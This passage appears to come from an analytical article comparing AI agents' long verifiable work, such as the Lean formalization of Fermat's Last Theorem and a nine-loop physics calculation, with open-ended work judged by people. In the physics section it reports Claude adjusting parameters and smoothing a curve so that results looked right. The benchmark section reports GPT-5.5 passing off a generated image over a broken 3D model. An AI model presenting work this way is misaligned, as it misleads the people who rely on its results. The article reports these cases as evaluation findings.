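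The Fermat run involved some of both kinds of work. Once a correct statement was on the dependency graph, an agent could prove it without knowing much about the rest, and Martin describes the proof as a good task for a team because the work can be split up. But METR excludes tasks that people can split trivially, and this split was not trivial. The August agents had to find the pieces, discover that some were false or too hard, and replace them in ways that still supported everything that depended on them, which is much more like debugging. In the thousand-agent repeat, Anthropic supplied 60 statements and the definitions they needed, so the second team started with some of the splitting already done.

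Even with perfect data, it might be unclear what a very long horizon means. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with no feedback at all. METR says there is no right answer, because its tasks are all self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a person. Most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The Fermat agents collaborated, but with copies of the same model, which is probably easier than working with people who have different knowledge and goals.

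### Agent-hours and tokens

The agents' work can still be measured in agent-hours, by multiplying the 264 hours in eleven days by the number of agents. Anthropic says only that there were "dozens" of agents, so the table gives totals for three possible sizes of the August team. These totals are upper limits, because agents may have been idle some of the time.

| | August, if 24 agents | August, if 50 agents | August, if 100 agents | Thousand-agent repeat |
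|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed hours | 264 | 264 | 264 | 28.7 |
| Agent-hours, at most | 6,336 | 13,200 | 26,400 | 28,700 |
| Output tokens per agent | 250 million | 120 million | 60 million | 2 million |
| Output tokens per agent per second | 263 | 126 | 63 | 19 |

The last row is a rough check on the team's size. At 60 tokens a second each, about 105 copies of the model would have to write without a break to produce six billion tokens in eleven days. So either the August team was at the large end of "dozens", the model wrote faster than that, or agents started helpers of their own, as Claude Code allows.

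The August run used 50 agents and proved 30,300 theorems, an average of at most 26 minutes of agent time per theorem. Some pieces took much longer. An agent finished the Langlands–Tunnell step in two hours and sixteen minutes, which is about five times the average but still far short of the run's eleven days.

Token counts support the same conclusion. A Noqta programming tutorial for Claude Fable 5 lists the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, as one million tokens. The internal model used in August may have had a different limit. If it was similar, the 200,000 output tokens behind an average theorem would fit in one window, with room for definitions and error messages. An agent's 120 million tokens over the whole run would fill 120 windows, so each agent must have summarised or dropped earlier work many times. In the repeat, an average agent wrote only enough to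 fill two windows.

Agent-hours are a poor measure of the size of the job. The repeat proved the same theorem as a team of 50 agents had in August, using more than twice as many agent-hours but a third of the output tokens. Elapsed time is no better, since adding agents can shorten it.

The repeat does put an upper limit on the time taken by steps that had to happen in order. Some steps in a project have to wait for others, however many workers there are, just as a program has to be written before it can be tested. Given the 60 statements, their definitions and the 47 lemmas, Claude finished the whole job within 28.7 hours, so the steps that had to happen in order took at most that long. The rest of those tens of thousands of agent-hours ran in parallel.

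### How long would people have taken?

To compare the run with METR's trend, we would need the human working time for the whole proof. The available evidence gives only a wide range.

The low end comes from Buzzard's five-year grant, which The Next Web contrasts with the agents' eleven days. One person working 2,000 hours a year would work 10,000 hours in that time. But the grant is worth about £1 million, and if a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, it pays for ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Neither figure exactly matches the agents' task, because Buzzard's project differs in scope from their proof.

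A higher estimate starts from Buzzard's figure of 2,000 to 3,000 pages for the full proof. If one person needs a 40-hour week to formalize a page, the total is 80,000 to 120,000 hours, or 40 to 60 working years. That isn't absurd, since even the shorter version of the proof is almost as long as Mathlib was after eight and a half years of work by a large community.

The number of doublings between a model's horizon and these totals is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Going from 16 to 20,000 hours, for example, is a factor of 1,250, or 10.3 doublings. The first two rows of the table start from Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6 and the point where METR's older tasks become unreliable, respectively. The third starts from a more recent but less direct estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam converts scores on a broad index of AI capability into METR's units and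 gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. With the illustrative β of 0.6, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 130 hours.

| Starting 50% horizon | Doublings to 10,000 hours | Doublings to 20,000 hours | Doublings to 120,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | 9.7 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| 16 hours (METR's limit) | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.9 |
| 130 hours (from Naam's conversion) | 6.3 | 7.3 | 9.9 |

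Naam cites the 26.7-hour figure but disputes it, because OpenAI's records of its own staff's work imply an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes. The third row is therefore generous. METR's human times could be off by a factor of 2.3, but that would add or remove only 1.2 doublings, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how long people would need.

At 131 days per doubling, 10.3 doublings take about 3.7 years. If the run showed a 50% horizon of 20,000 hours, a model comparable to Fable 5.1 would have jumped that far ahead of the trend within a few months of METR's May notice. No other evidence about that model suggests such a jump.

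A better explanation is that the agents never had to complete a 20,000-hour task in one attempt. Dividing the human estimates by the 29,511 theorems in the final proof gives the average human time for each:

| Human time for the whole proof | Average per theorem | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 20 minutes | 97% |
| 20,000 hours | 41 minutes | 94% |
| 120,000 hours | 4.1 hours | 77% |

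The last column uses the illustrative curve from earlier, with a 16-hour horizon and β of 0.6. On that curve, a model attempting the entire 20,000-hour proof as one task would succeed about 0.2% of the time. Real success rates were probably lower than those in the table, because the curve describes software tasks and the hardest theorems were much harder than average. But with Lean, the agents could retry any piece that failed, so they didn't need a high success rate.

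The average piece was thus well within the range that METR had already measured in early 2026, even if the whole proof would have taken people 60 years. The run fits the existing trend in time horizons. More surprisingly, the agents could divide decades of human work into pieces this small and put them back together, an ability that METR's chart does not measure.

### What the tokens cost

The Next Web calculated a cost of $300,000 for the August run using a price of $50 per million output tokens, which Noqta also gives as Fable 5's list price. The $300,000 works out to about $10 for each theorem in the final proof, or $15 for each hour of human work if people would have needed 20,000 hours. At the same price per token, the repeat's two billion tokens would cost about $100,000.

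These figures omit input tokens, which could change them considerably because an agent usually has to reread the conversation each time it acts. If the August agents read ten tokens for every one they wrote, their 60 billion input tokens would add $600,000 at Fable 5's input price of $10 per million. AI companies usually charge much less for text that a model has just read, often about a tenth of the normal price, which would cut the extra cost to $60,000 if it applied to all the input. So a customer might have paid anything from about $360,000 to $900,000, not counting the machines that ran Lean or the failed attempts.

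### Other long runs that a program could check

The Fermat run is one of several in which teams of agents worked for days toward a result that a program could check. In the smallest, Anthropic's researchers had agents formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days on three personal subscriptions. At $200 a month each, the price that Chen and colleagues assume for similar projects, three days' use would cost about $60 in total. Formalizing Vinogradov's theorem is a far smaller task than formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, but it took the agents two and a half times as long as the thousand-agent team needed for Fermat.

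A project outside mathematics was also divided into short pieces. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents worked on shared code without active human intervention, and their 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system's kernel on three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about $10 a session. A successful build is weaker evidence than a Lean proof, because a compiler can build Linux correctly and still mishandle other programs.

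The closest match to the August run is the formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom Math (2026) reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its staff directed dozens of agents, which formalized the proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. That is about 625 pages a day, compared with 180 to 270 for Fermat in August. But Buzzard had expected Fermat's pages to be unusually hard to formalize, so the higher rate doesn't show that Axiom Math's agents were better.

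| Run | Agents | Elapsed time | Agent-hours, at most | Role of people during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | dozens | 11 days | 13,200 if 50 agents | occasional instructions |
| Fermat, repeat | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 28,700 | none reported; automatic reminders |
| Vinogradov's theorem | not given | 3 days | unknown | not described |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 28,800 if 50 agents | direction by staff |
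| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 880,000 | not described |

In the last row, unlike the others, the agents had no finished human proof to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (Live Science, 2026) reports the number of agents and the time they took, as well as a dispute over whether OpenAI had drawn on a mathematician's unpublished work. The upper limit on agent-hours for the 10,000 agents is about 67 times that for an August team of 50.

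It would be even harder to estimate how long that proof would take people than it is for Fermat. METR averages the times of the people who complete a task, and nobody had completed this one. The agents may also have spent much of their time on approaches that failed, as mathematicians working on an open problem do. People who formalize a known proof can at least estimate the time by multiplying its page count by the time per page.

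## Do agents do as well on long tasks that no program can check?

Agents do much worse on long tasks that people have to judge, although their scores on those tasks are rising quickly. An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. But when the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 some of its own staff's work, the model fell short of what Epoch expects from an employee. So did the other five models in the test, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

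### What the Fermat agents had in their favour

| Advantage | In the Fermat runs | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed goal | One line of Lean that never changed | Agents have to work out what someone wants, and may do the wrong job well |
| Fast, nearly perfect checking | Lean accepts or rejects each proof | Mistakes stay in the work, and agents build on them |
| Separable parts | An agent can prove a statement without knowing what it is for | Changes collide, or finished parts don't fit together |
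| Cheap retries | A failed proof costs only tokens and computing time | Each new version takes up a reviewer's time |
| A known route | A 154-page exposition, or a list of milestones | Agents can spend days on an approach that can't work |
| Harmless failure | A rejected proof changes nothing | A bad attempt can lose data, money or a customer, so agents have to act more cautiously |

Most of these advantages depend on the checker. Suppose a client asks an agent to draw a floor plan from an old scan and some photographs. The client may not know exactly what they want until they see a draft. They won't look at thirty drafts, so the agent can't make up for a low success rate by trying again, as the Fermat agents could.

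The known route may matter less. Agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without one, though they had a proof checker. Anthropic's later work on open physics problems also lacked a known route.

### Freelance projects

The broadest test of work that people judge is the Remote Labor Index, which Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. That is an average of about 25 hours and $580 per project.

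An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare this work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test that gives agents a fair chance. Each agent gets a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output, a second agent plays a demanding client and sends the work back for revision.

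| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

These results predate Fable 5.2. In one project, the client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different cut. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but a close look showed crude, rounded prongs. The center shows three of Fable 5's projects on its page and says a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

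The models succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken a professional longer, so METR's time horizon doesn't work as a measure here. Models can't yet do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they need only minutes for some others that would take a person hours. With at most 38 successes across projects of different lengths, a modest effect of length would be hard to see. Still, length is not the main obstacle, since the models also fail at most of the short projects.

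A high score wouldn't show that agents could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A real freelancer also has to find out what the client means and respond when the client changes their mind.

### When an AI does the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the center tried replacing it with an agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers tuned this judge on four older models until it accepted about 3% of their work, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. When they tried it on two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the share that human evaluators accepted for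 that model.

For Opus 4.8, that means the judge accepted about 45 projects and people accepted 20. Even if the judge also accepted all 20 of those, people rejected more than half of the projects it accepted.

An agent that keeps trying until Lean accepts its work ends up with a correct proof. If an agent kept trying with this judge, it would get more work accepted, but at least half of the accepted work would probably still be bad. That share could rise, because the judge might eventually accept a bad version of a very hard project by chance. On a long job, the agent would then build on that version.

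GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how an automated judge can go wrong. The brief asked for realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was bare and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, and today's agents are still weak at operating that kind of software. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

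### Code that a maintainer would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes go into its code, and they may reject a change that passes every test. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, measures whether maintainers would accept a model's work. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the maintainers write the criteria, and programs and a language model then apply them, so nobody reviews each answer by hand. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Another checks that the agent's own tests fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. Others limit how much code the agent may change, or have a language model review the code's style. The maintainers mark some criteria as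 blockers, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to where the function currently sends its output. If somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but a test of what the user sees today would miss it because the message is the same either way.

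Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on October 27, 2026, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on things an agent should infer without being asked. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
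|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 two weeks after Cognition published this table. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 50.9% on version 1.1, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the scores aren't the share of solutions a maintainer would accept. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared all the blockers at least 45.5% of the time on version 2.0.

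The models are much closer together on version 1.1 than on 2.0, where Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower and Kimi K3 more than 26 points lower. Larger changes and stricter standards probably both contributed, but the scores don't show how much each mattered. Cognition sells SWE-2, one of the models it ranks, though SWE-2 lost more than half its score on 2.0. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

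### Work inside a research group

Epoch's test of AI models on its own work is smaller but closer to an ordinary job. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks that range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, with an average of 65% of the available marks.

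A draft that scores 65% may save much less than 65% of the work, because an editor still has to find what is wrong with it, and that can take as long as writing it. In a Lean project, by contrast, a person can see immediately which theorems are still unproved.

The remaining faults may also be getting harder to describe, which would make it harder to write criteria that catch them. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and found it often as good as a human expert. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts. This is one person's impression.

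### Groups of agents without a proof checker

The Fermat agents worked together well once they had a good shared record. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on how groups of Claude agents perform on other kinds of work.

The agents did best at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent then decided which findings were new and valid. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the group's flaws were in places where Anthropic hadn't told the independent agents to look. In the places both searched, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

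This task suits a group because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. The agents did much worse when their work had to fit together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building the fantasy game mentioned earlier, and the games were all bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn.

The groups had different problems coordinating. With 80 agents, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 group asked to merge 876 changes into the shared code and the Opus 4.6 group asked to merge 980, but most of these requests failed, often because the changes conflicted with one another. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while also working on one another's files, but their game was also poor.

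In one version of the experiment, Anthropic made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference. The thousand-agent repeat had a similar hierarchy, so having a lead agent probably doesn't explain the repeat's success on its own.

Copies of one model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch with the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. A shared record that lets only one agent claim each task, like the database in the thousand-agent repeat, prevents this kind of pile-up.

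Another experiment tested whether agents can pool what they know. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. In 400 trials per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

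The Fermat agents had less need to persuade one another. An agent that thought a statement was false could submit a disproof, and the platform would accept it even if every other agent disagreed. When agents choose together whom to hire, the one agent that knows the crucial fact has to convince the rest.

Adding agents may also help less as models improve, according to *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

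### Long software projects

Software falls between a proof and a floor plan, because programs can check some of what people want from it. Carlini's C compiler, which 16 agents wrote in early 2026, had to pass a demanding automatic test, which was to build the Linux kernel. At first the agents couldn't divide this test among themselves, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files, so that different agents met different bugs and could make progress again.

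The finished compiler passed the test, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimizations turned off. The agents ran on Opus 4.6, one of the models that merged little of its work in the game experiment. The comparison isn't fair, because the compiler team had far more time. But the team also had a test that each agent could use to check whether its last change had helped, and no such test exists for whether a game is fun.

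For other projects, it matters a great deal who judges the result. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", but this is the company's assessment of its own product. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for independent evaluation in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, using Google's project as their example. The $916 price means very little without an agreed standard for what counts as an "operating system", which could be anything from a demonstration that starts up and displays some text to something people could use every day.

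### Is the gap growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who helped write that article, went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change.

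The way models are trained gives good reason to expect such a gap. If a program can check a task, a company can have a model attempt it millions of times and reward the successes, without paying anyone to grade the attempts. The latest models fit this pattern. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

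The best reply is that people can turn open-ended tasks into ones a program can check. Refereeing a proof was a matter of human judgement until mathematicians learned to write proofs in Lean, and FrontierCode does something similar for a maintainer's taste in code. This takes a lot of work, though. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours to write, about as long as professionals needed to do all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. An AI company can reuse such tasks for many models and training runs, but a client who wants one floor plan would spend more on the checker than on the plan.

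Scores on open-ended work are rising too. The best result on the Remote Labor Index went from 6 projects to 38 in under eight months, doubling about every three months. METR's time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, so progress on freelance work looks no slower. But some of the improvement came from better software around the models and larger budgets. The share of projects completed also can't keep doubling for long, because three more doublings would take it past 100%.

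The two trends use different units, so comparing them can't show whether the gap is growing. The Remote Labor Index allows a more direct comparison, because its automated judge and human evaluators graded the same projects. Between the older models and Opus 4.8, the judge's acceptance rate rose about sixfold, from 3% to 18.8%, while the human evaluators' rate increased by a factor of about 2.5, from 3.3% to 8.3%. On this evidence, the models improved faster at satisfying a program than at satisfying people, as Kapoor and his co-authors would expect. But the center had tuned the judge to agree with people about the older models, so part of the difference may come from the tuning not carrying over to new ones.

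## Has Claude done the same with open problems in physics?

Claude has solved open problems in physics, and it worked on at least one of them for days with almost no human input. These answers were new, whereas the Fermat agents formalized an existing proof. But physicists had stated the problems precisely, and the checks on the answers were weaker than Lean's. The one problem with a known token count took about a hundredth as many tokens as Fermat's Last Theorem.

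### Two closely supervised cases

In *Vibe Physics*, published in March 2026, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that works there. He had picked a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student that he was confident he could do himself. Every leading model failed when he asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, so he had Claude work from a plan of 102 small tasks and steered it with text prompts alone. The paper took two weeks instead of the usual year, went through more than 110 drafts and used 36 million tokens.

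After three days, Claude had a 20-page draft that looked professional, but much of it was wrong. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree and smoothed one curve to make it look nicer. It had also copied the central formula, on which all the later results depended, from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem, and Claude then fixed it after a two-sentence prompt. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but all three models missed some terms in a few places, which left Schwartz as the only reliable checker.

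In another case, Claude supplied the main idea. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* describes how Francesco Zamponi and the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi got past a problem about jamming, the point at which loose spheres suddenly lock into a rigid but disordered mass. Two numbers, a and b, describe how the contact forces and the gaps between the spheres are distributed at that point. In 2014, Parisi, Zamponi and their colleagues calculated them as about 0.2921 and 0.7079. The numbers seemed to add up to exactly 1, but for ten years nobody in the group could prove it.

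Parisi suggested asking an AI. He and Zamponi first had Claude reproduce the old numerical results and then asked it why a + b = 1. Its argument was essentially right but contained small errors, which took several rounds to fix. Zamponi says the "core intuition" was Claude's. The physicists had been looking for a complicated explanation, such as a hidden symmetry, but the answer was much simpler. They published the whole conversation with their paper, so readers can see who contributed what.

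### The nine-loop challenge

On August 7, the day the Fermat agents started work, the science writer Matt von Hippel (2026) challenged AI companies in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*. A former researcher on scattering amplitudes, he wrote that he would start to worry when AI solved one of that field's big outstanding problems. One of his examples was whether a theory called N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops. Anthropic chose another, the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory at nine loops.

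A scattering amplitude is a number that tells physicists how likely particles are to collide in one way and fly off in another. The probability depends on the square of its size. Physicists can rarely calculate an amplitude exactly, so they add up a series of corrections:

A = A₀ + A₁g + A₂g² + A₃g³ + …

Here A is the amplitude, g measures how strongly the particles interact, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the one-loop, two-loop and three-loop corrections. The word "loop" comes from the diagrams physicists draw of a collision, where a closed loop represents particles that appear and disappear along the way. If g is small, each correction matters less than the one before it but is much harder to calculate. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

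N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory is a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. It does not describe real particles, but its extra symmetries let physicists take calculations much further and try out new methods. In this theory, they can write most of the information in a six-particle amplitude as a long sum of "words", each with a number in front. The words use an alphabet of nine letters, where each letter stands for a combination of the particles' energies and angles. A word has two letters for every loop, so the number of possible words grows by a factor of 81 each time:

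| Loops | Year of the result | Letters in a word | Possible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2011 | 6 | 531,441 |
| 5 | 2016 | 10 | 3.5 billion |
| 7 | 2019 | 14 | 23 trillion |
| 8 | 2023 | 16 | 1.9 quadrillion |
| 9 | 2026 | 18 | 150 quadrillion |

The laws of physics rule out almost all of these words. For example, only three of the nine letters can come first. But the number of remaining words still grows quickly.

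People reached eight loops by a shortcut. In *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, Dixon and Liu (2023) used a surprising relation between the amplitude and a different quantity, called a form factor, that physicists had already calculated to eight loops. This gave the amplitude on a two-dimensional slice of a three-dimensional range of possible collisions, and there were very few ways to extend it to the rest. The record was still eight loops in April 2026, when Lance Dixon, of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and Stanford, reviewed the subject at a conference. The written version, *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026), also reports patterns in such results that seem to hold for any number of loops. A ninth loop gives physicists more data for finding and testing such patterns.

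Claude used the "bootstrap" method that Dixon and others had developed. Instead of working through diagrams, the physicist writes down the most general possible answer with unknown coefficients, then uses physical rules to fix them. Here is a made-up example with two letters, x and y, and words of length two:

c₁xx + c₂xy + c₃yx + c₄yy

Suppose the answer must stay the same when x and y change places. Then c₁ = c₄ and c₂ = c₃. If the same letter also can't appear twice in a row, then c₁ = 0. If a simpler calculation of a special case gives c₂ = 2, the only answer left is 2xy + 2yx. At nine loops, the same reasoning leads to a huge system of linear equations. A wrong rule often leaves the equations with no solution, which can help reveal mistakes.

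### What people did, and what it cost

At the end of August, two Anthropic physicists told von Hippel that they had met his challenge. 张 writes that they ran Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, in Claude Science, the company's system for researchers. Their prompt described the problem in one sentence, and after that they only asked for a progress report every few hours. Claude worked for several days. It did the calculation in two independent ways, and the results agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026) reports that one part of the answer has 30 billion terms when written out in full.

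Dixon then verified the result independently, and the files are public. He said that most theorists around him had long accepted that language models would change physics but hadn't known when it would happen to them, and that for him it happened on September 1.

Comparing 100,000 coefficients would expose nearly any arithmetic error, and few people know the method better than Dixon. But the same model did both calculations, so both could rest on the same wrong assumption about the form of the answer. A proof in Lean would have to justify that assumption or list it as an axiom.

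Published figures for the cost range from about $1,000 to several thousand dollars. They are consistent if the lower figure covers one route, which 张 puts at $1,000 to $2,000, and the higher covers both. The figure of about $1,000 comes from von Hippel's *It Got to My Field* (2026), which adds that at least 90% of the computing cost went to the language model rather than the calculation it set up. Von Hippel finds it "crazy" that the job took about ten times the computing power it would have needed if a person had written the code.

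Judging by these figures, one agent, or at most a handful, probably did the work on each route. At Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million output tokens, $900 buys at most 18 million. One copy of the model writing 60 tokens a second would produce that many in about three and a half days, which fits a run of several days. Even $4,000 would buy only 80 million output tokens, a little over 1% of what the August run used on Fermat.

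Anthropic paid von Hippel to write about the result on its website, as his post there discloses. On his own blog, he says he charged roughly what he would have earned from journalism in the same time, accepted only light edits, and signed nothing, not even a confidentiality agreement. He also says he hasn't seen the logs of the run, so the account of the one-sentence prompt and the hands-off supervision depends on Anthropic's word. He found that account believable, partly because the model is public and other scientists would soon notice if the company had exaggerated.

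Anthropic contacted Dixon only after Claude had finished. Von Hippel was "more than a little blindsided", having expected the company to approach one of the scientists first, as AI companies usually had until then.

### How hard was it?

Von Hippel had deliberately chosen a problem that looked hard to compute. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), he explains that nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it, whereas the difficulty of a computation seemed easier to judge. He expected that anyone without a great deal of computing power would need a new technique to solve it.

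He was wrong about that, because the existing recipe was enough. Another group got most of the same result at around the same time, with much less help from AI. The eight-loop record that Claude broke was also only three years old, not twelve as an editor's note with 张's report says. Twelve years is how long people took to get from three loops to eight.

Von Hippel still calls the result a significant next step in an ongoing research programme. The recipe is long and difficult, and he expects many people to be surprised that an affordable system can follow it with so little guidance. He wasn't very surprised, because he had been watching what scientists were doing with these tools. He thinks the result shows a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do, though little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

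### Does the black hole appear suddenly?

On November 17, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) announced two more results, which it credits to Fable 5.2. One is about the Hawking–Page transition. In 1983, Stephen Hawking and Don Page studied black holes in anti-de Sitter space, a universe whose curvature keeps heat in like a closed box. When this universe is cold, it contains only thin radiation. Above a certain temperature, a large black hole is more stable, and one abruptly forms.

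Physicists can study the same transition without gravity. In 1997, Juan Maldacena proposed that a theory of gravity in this kind of universe is equivalent to a theory of particles on its boundary. In the best-understood example, the particle theory is N=4 super-Yang–Mills, the theory in the nine-loop problem. The black hole corresponds to a phase in which particles called gluons are free, and the universe without one corresponds to a phase in which they are confined. When the particles interact strongly, the calculation is easy using the theory of gravity and shows an abrupt transition, but when they interact weakly, physicists have to use the particle theory.

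Ofer Aharony, Shiraz Minwalla and three colleagues did most of that work in 2003. They showed that near the transition, the behaviour of the whole system depends on one simple function:

F(r) = a r² + b r⁴

- r measures how free the gluons are. It is 0 when they are confined, and this formula holds up to r = 1/2.
- F is the free energy in suitable units, and the system settles at the value of r where F is lowest.
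- a is a coefficient that falls as the temperature rises, eventually passing through zero.
- b is a coefficient that depends on how the particles interact.

If b is positive, r stays at 0 until a becomes negative, and then grows smoothly according to r² = −a/(2b). A second smooth change comes when r reaches 1/2. If b is negative, F(1/2) = a/4 + b/16 falls below F(0) = 0 while a is still positive, and the system jumps from r = 0 to around r = 1/2. Finding out whether the transition is smooth or abrupt therefore required finding the sign of b.

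This takes a three-loop calculation on a curved space. The same group did it in 2005 for a theory with only gluons and found that b was negative. But N=4 super-Yang–Mills has several other types of particle, and each adds many more diagrams. Elia (2026), in *Claude resuelve dos problemas abiertos sobre agujeros negros*, describes the calculation Claude completed as pending since 2003. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) gives the answer from a preprint dated November 7:

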